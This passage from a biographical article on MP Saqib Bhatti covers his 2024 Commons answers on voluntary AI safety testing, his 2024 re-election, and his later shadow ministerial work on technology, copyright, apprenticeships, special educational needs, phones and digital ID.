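Sir Chris Bryant, replying for Labour, joked that ChatGPT could have written the statement. He then asked many questions, and Bhatti answered only some of them.

| Bryant's question | Bhatti's reply |
|---|---|
| What legal force would the shared risk thresholds have in the UK? | No answer |
| Were companies still "marking their own homework"? | He agreed that the agreements were voluntary |
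| Had companies kept their Bletchley commitments, and had they shared models with the institute before release? | No answer |
| Had China signed the ministerial statement? | No answer, though he later told Logan that China should be "in the room" |
| Did "malicious actors" include states? | He would not give details, but said that the government had prepared to protect the election |
| Why had the government not brought in binding rules? | It would legislate when the time was right |
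| What was the plan for copyright, now that talks on a voluntary code had collapsed? | Work was continuing |

The question about access to models before release mattered most, because the voluntary system depended on that access. Bhatti's statement said the institute had carried out its first tests on models before deployment, so at least one developer had cooperated. He did not say which, or whether any had refused. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul.

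Bhatti then attacked Labour, saying that it kept talking about legislation but could not say what it would legislate for. Bryant had just said that a Labour government would require the most powerful frontier AI companies to report before training a model above a certain capability threshold, to test it for safety and to keep their information secure. This plan was short on detail, such as where the threshold would be, but it was more specific than Bhatti's own promise to legislate at the right time.

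Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party asked him to promise that AI regulation would not take as long as the Online Safety Act. He would not commit to that. When she asked about the electricity that AI uses, he talked instead about how computing power could help predict climate change.

### The government's line and his own

Most of what Bhatti said about regulation was government policy. He told the February meeting that he fundamentally believed binding measures would be premature, but as a minister he could hardly have said anything else, so the remark doesn't show whether he would have chosen the policy himself.

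His own views are clearer from what he chose to talk about. At the same meeting where he declined to give Anderljung a personal opinion, he said he had a personal mission to make sure that people talked as much about AI's opportunities as its risks. He recalled spending about 90% of an interview on opportunities, only for all the headlines to be about risk. He had declined to speculate about future law, but his mission concerned publicity, where a junior minister had more freedom.

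It also suited a government that called its policy "pro-innovation". In May he moved quickly from Bryant's questions to £2 billion of recent investment in Britain, and twice called safety an enabler of growth. He liked to talk about health, especially Brainomix, whose software helps hospitals identify strokes early.

Bhatti had visited Aival, a start-up with some government funding, and learned that how well a medical AI model works can depend on the scanner and how staff have calibrated it. He told MPs that independent verification was therefore very important. This example arguably supported Webster and Bryant, who wanted something similar for the most powerful general models, while Bhatti was content to rely on the cooperation of those models' developers.

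### What followed

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces a statement of 24 February 2025 in which Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. He said the institute did not focus on deciding what counted as bias, which other DSIT programmes dealt with. Labour did not bring in the binding rules that Bryant had promised. In a June 2026 debate published on Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper asked why the government had dropped its plan for cross-sector legislation. The minister Baroness Lloyd replied that regulators understood their own sectors and should regulate most AI at the point of use, much as Bhatti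 had said two years earlier.

As of early December 2026, Britain still has no binding law specifically on frontier AI safety. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the Financial Times has reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, which is close to the situation Bhatti had warned developers about. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes to conclude it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. When MPs asked him that day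 about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for a bill.

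## The 2024 election and opposition

### A redrawn seat

Meriden no longer existed as a constituency when Bhatti stood for re-election on 4 July 2024. A national boundary review, meant to give each MP a similar number of voters, had split it into three. Most of it went into the new constituency of Meriden and Solihull East. The remaining quarter of the new seat came from Elmdon and Silhill, two wards previously in the neighbouring Solihull seat. Elmdon added a Jaguar Land Rover factory, which Bhatti told MPs in September 2025 employs thousands of people.

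He won 16,792 votes (38.1%) and a majority of 4,584, according to UK Parliament's *Saqib Bhatti Elections won*. Labour's Sarah Alan came second with 12,208 votes (27.7%) and Reform UK's Malcolm Sedgley third with 8,753 (19.9%).

The standard figure for the fall in the Conservative share is 24.3 percentage points, measured from an estimated 62.4% in 2019. Meriden and Solihull East did not exist as a constituency then, and officials declare general election results by constituency, not by ward, so analysts had to estimate how people in the new area had voted, largely from local election results. Using the 63.4% that Bhatti won in 2019 gives a fall of 25.3 points, but that compares two different groups of voters.

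The Conservative share of the vote fell by about 20 points nationally and by more than that in Bhatti's seat, although the party's share generally fell most where it had been highest. Labour gained only 6.9 points in his seat. Reform's vote was almost twice his majority, and Reform has since won most of the council seats in Chelmsley Wood and Elmdon Heath. It may be as big a threat to him as Labour at the next election.

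### Shadowing his old department

From 19 July to 6 November 2024, according to UK Parliament, Bhatti was a shadow minister for health and for science and technology. In the science and technology role, he had to question the department he had just left. In a debate on technology in public services on 2 September, he asked what had happened to the AI bill that Peter Kyle, the new secretary of state, had promised in opposition. He also asked why it had not been ready for the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. The debate appears in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

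The question was odd, because Bhatti had said a few months earlier that binding rules would be premature. But he was accusing Labour of breaking a promise, and did not say that he now wanted a bill. He also sent DSIT written questions about AI, including one on when it would publish a consultation.

His main complaint that day was that Labour had dropped £1.3 billion of computing spending announced by the Conservatives. This included £800 million for an "exascale" supercomputer in Edinburgh, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Scientists use such computers for work like climate modelling. Much of the remaining money was for AI research. Bhatti said the decision undermined the entrepreneurs Kyle claimed to support, and called it "economic mutilation".

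When Bhatti raised the exascale project again on 16 October, Kyle replied that the Conservatives had committed to it without setting aside "one single penny", and called this a fraud on the scientific community. If Kyle was right, Labour had cancelled an unfunded promise rather than budgeted spending. Bhatti had been a minister in the department that made the promise, so he was poorly placed to complain about Labour's handling of it. His case for the machine itself was stronger, and in June 2025 the government revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million.

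Bhatti also told MPs that one of his last acts as a minister had been to ask officials to start updating the government's ten-year-old digital inclusion strategy. The election had interrupted the work, and he asked Labour to continue it. The Labour government published its own action plan the following February.

On 5 November, the day before he changed jobs, he supported Labour's regulations under the Online Safety Act. These made sharing intimate images without consent a "priority offence", which requires platforms to take steps to prevent it as well as respond to complaints. He said platforms did not need to wait for the act's deadlines before improving safety, as he had argued in office. He also described himself as the minister responsible for implementing the act from the time it became law, although it became law almost three weeks before his appointment.

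Bhatti's work on health was less visible. His website lists written questions on GP funding and on whether the government would ringfence dentistry money in the budgets of integrated care boards, the regional bodies that plan and pay for NHS services. Ringfencing would stop a board from using dentistry money to cover a hospital's shortfall.

### Culture, media and sport

Kemi Badenoch became Conservative leader in November 2024 and moved Bhatti to culture, media and sport, where he stayed until 22 July 2025. Ben Spencer took over science and technology, as Eastern Eye's *Saqib Bhatti, Gagan Mohindra among new shadow ministerial appointments* reported.

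The new brief ranged from tourism to the 80th anniversary of VE Day, and it also brought him back to AI. In May 2025 he told ministers that artists, writers and publishers were "fighting for their professional lives" because AI companies were using their work to build models, according to Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Bhatti*. He asked why the government would not end the problem.

A year earlier Chris Bryant had asked Bhatti much the same thing, and Bhatti had said only that work was continuing. Labour had since consulted on letting developers train models on copyrighted material unless the owner opted out. Many artists opposed this because they would have to find out who was using their work and object. That spring, during a long argument with the Lords over its data bill, the government said it would study the economic effects before changing the law. Bhatti now sounded much more sympathetic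 to rights holders than he had as a technology minister, though this was not quite a reversal because he had never committed to a solution.

In June he questioned the minister about new rules on foreign investment in newspapers. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, part of which he had taken through the Commons, had banned foreign states from owning British papers. Labour's regulations allowed state-owned investors to hold up to 15%, so that papers could raise money from funds that had no say in what they printed.

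Bhatti also spoke in a debate on churches on 13 May, according to Parallel Parliament. In December 2025, after leaving the culture post, he told Keir Starmer, then prime minister, that ten churches in Starmer's constituency were at risk, and asked him to reconsider the government's policy. Parallel Parliament records that Starmer said the government did support churches and that he was holding a reception for them that afternoon, but he did not say whether he would reconsider.

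### Education

Bhatti became a shadow education minister on 22 July 2025, replacing Neil O'Brien and working under Laura Trott, the shadow education secretary. His first criticisms, made to the trade paper FE Week, were about apprenticeships and tax. He said Labour's plan to stop funding level 7 apprenticeships for people over 22 "hurts social mobility and reduces opportunity" (*Saqib Bhatti appointed as Conservative shadow education minister*).

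Level 7 apprenticeships are at the same level as a master's degree. Employers had used them to train accountants, solicitors and senior managers, partly with money from a levy on large companies' pay bills. From January 2026 the government stopped funding many of them for new apprentices aged 22 and over, because ministers wanted to spend the money on younger people starting at lower levels. The Northern Irish MP Jim Shannon called the change "a blow to the industry" in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2025).

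The case for the change is that many level 7 apprentices already had degrees and good jobs, and their employers could afford to train them. Bhatti's case is strongest for people who did not go to university at 18 and would reach level 7 only in their mid-twenties. As a former accountant, he also has some personal knowledge of the matter. In *Backing our next Generation* (Bhatti, 2026), he argued that apprenticeships let people qualify without large debts, and he named accountancy as one of the professions.

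His other early complaint was that tax rises and inconsistent funding made it hard for further education colleges to plan. Employers' national insurance had gone up in April 2025, and colleges could not easily raise their prices to cover it because the government sets the rates for most of their income. The government gave colleges a grant towards the extra cost, but private training providers had to cover it themselves.

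#### The apprenticeships exchange

In the Commons on 20 April 2026, Bhatti said that any increase in apprenticeships came from a last-minute rush to start level 7 courses before the funding ended, and that, excluding level 7, apprenticeship vacancies were at their lowest since 2020. Josh MacAlister, the minister, replied that the Conservatives would pay for their plan by "cutting opportunities in higher education", according to Parallel Parliament. Earlier in the session, ministers had promoted 19 new technical excellence colleges and a package to create 50,000 more apprenticeships for young people, according to Westminster Brief.

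A rush before the deadline is plausible, because employers had a good reason to bring courses forward. But Bhatti conflated vacancies with level 7 starts. Vacancies are advertised jobs, and many level 7 apprentices already work for the company that trains them, so they never answer an advertisement. A fall in vacancies suggests fewer openings for school leavers, but it is weak evidence of how many people started level 7.

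MacAlister made a similar slip when he told MPs that the Conservatives would double the number of apprenticeships. *Britain needs fewer rip-off degrees and more apprentices* (Bhatti, 2026) describes a promise to double the apprenticeship budget, which would fund twice as many places only if the average cost stayed the same. The party would raise the money by cutting funding for degrees that lead to poor job prospects, so MacAlister's description of the cuts was fair, though Bhatti would say that those courses offered little opportunity.

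The two men also disagreed about student loans. The Conservatives wanted to stop charging interest above inflation on "plan 2" loans, held by most English students who started university between 2012 and 2022. MacAlister quoted the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research group, as saying that this would cost £4 billion and make no immediate difference to most graduates' monthly repayments. This is because graduates repay a fixed percentage of their earnings above a threshold, whatever the interest rate. Lower interest helps those who will eventually clear the loan by letting them do so sooner. Bhatti replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Getting Britain Working Again* (2026), that Labour's own 6% cap would still leave graduates paying interest above inflation.

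#### Special educational needs

Much of his work in this post has concerned children with special educational needs and disabilities. In January 2026 he asked how the government would fill a £6 billion gap in their funding. The minister Georgia Gould said money for any remaining deficits would come from across government, and accused him of spreading fear among parents (Parallel Parliament, *Key Stage 1 Curriculum*, 2026).

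When ministers published their reforms, Bhatti concentrated on timing. Changes to education, health and care plans, the legal documents that set out the support a child must get, would not begin until about September 2030. He pointed out in April that a six-year-old would be 10 or 11 by then, and that the reform would come too late for a family with a teenager. His point about delay was a good one, but he had also questioned whether families would lose enforceable rights under the new system, and anyone with that worry might prefer the government to take its time.

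### Phones, digital identity and AI

Bhatti has stayed interested in technology since leaving his ministerial post. In a January 2026 debate on a petition about play in primary schools, he called for an official ban on phones in schools and argued that children would play more if they spent less time on social media. The chair twice told him to return to the subject of the petition.

His call for a ban went further than the policy of the government he had served in, which issued guidance in February 2024 telling schools to prohibit phones but did not make it law. As a minister he had been more cautious about children's use of phones and social media, telling MPs in a debate listed on his website that his position did "not rule out taking a precautionary approach". The call was also in tension with the rest of his January speech, in which he attacked Labour for taking decisions away from headteachers.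 He could have argued that a national rule makes it easier for heads to stand up to parents, but he did not.

In April, Labour moved to write a school phone ban into law, according to SEN Magazine's *Government amendment to children’s wellbeing and schools bill to replace existing guidance*. Pepe Di'Iasio, who leads a union for school leaders, said the ban would change little because most schools already had such policies, and asked for money for lockers or pouches instead. According to Westminster Brief, ministers did not accept an immediate age limit of 16 for social media, which Trott had campaigned for, and said they were consulting widely so that they could act quickly afterwards.

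Bhatti drew on his experience as a minister when he argued against digital ID. Starmer had announced in September 2025 that people would need a digital ID to prove their right to work in Britain, and almost 3 million people, including about 4,500 of Bhatti's constituents, signed a petition against it. In the debate on the petition on 8 December (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Bhatti said that people currently gave up their data voluntarily and that the new scheme would take away their consent. He said it "opens the door to tyranny" and would not stop small boats crossing the Channel.

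This is mostly consistent with his time in office, when the government planned to set standards for private identity services that people could choose to use. But some of his other arguments would count against voluntary schemes as well, such as his claim that no system in the world was secure enough to protect data.

Bhatti had visited Estonia as a minister and thought its digital ID worked there because of the threat from Russia, which might one day force the country to move its records abroad. That is a good reason for Estonia to keep copies of its records in another country, as it does, but it does not explain why Estonians also find digital ID useful for signing contracts and filing tax returns. Kevin Bonavia, a Labour MP, asked in the same debate why Britain should not learn from neighbours that already had such systems. In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement to use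 the digital ID for work, which met Bhatti's main objection, and then consulted on a revised scheme. Bhatti's website has carried a survey on digital ID.

He has said much less about AI, and little about regulating frontier models since he left the technology post. In March 2026 he asked what the government was doing about AI-driven plagiarism in schools. The Department for Education replied that pupils take most GCSE and A-level assessments as supervised written exams without internet access, and that exam boards can disqualify those who cheat, according to Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Bhatti*. The reply is reassuring about exams but less so about homework and coursework, where a teacher has to judge whether the pupil did the work. By July Beyond the Vote had counted 51 written questions from him to DSIT since the election, more than to any department except education.

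### The September 2026 reshuffle

Badenoch reorganised her team in September 2026, and the Conservative Party's *Conservatives announce new Shadow Cabinet* (2026) confirmed that Trott would stay at education. Bhatti stayed on her team as shadow minister of state, with Rebecca Smith and Patrick Spencer as junior members. ConservativeHome lists Ben Spencer, who had succeeded Bhatti in the technology brief two years earlier, as shadow minister for AI in the shadow Cabinet Office team. Nick Timothy, whom Bhatti had beaten to the Meriden nomination, remained in the Shadow Cabinet as shadow justice secretary.

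The education team also faced a new opponent in Lucy Powell, who had become education secretary in July and took her first Commons questions in the job on 14 September (Whittaker, 2026, *Powell's first education questions*). UK Parliament's record gives no end date for Bhatti's education post.
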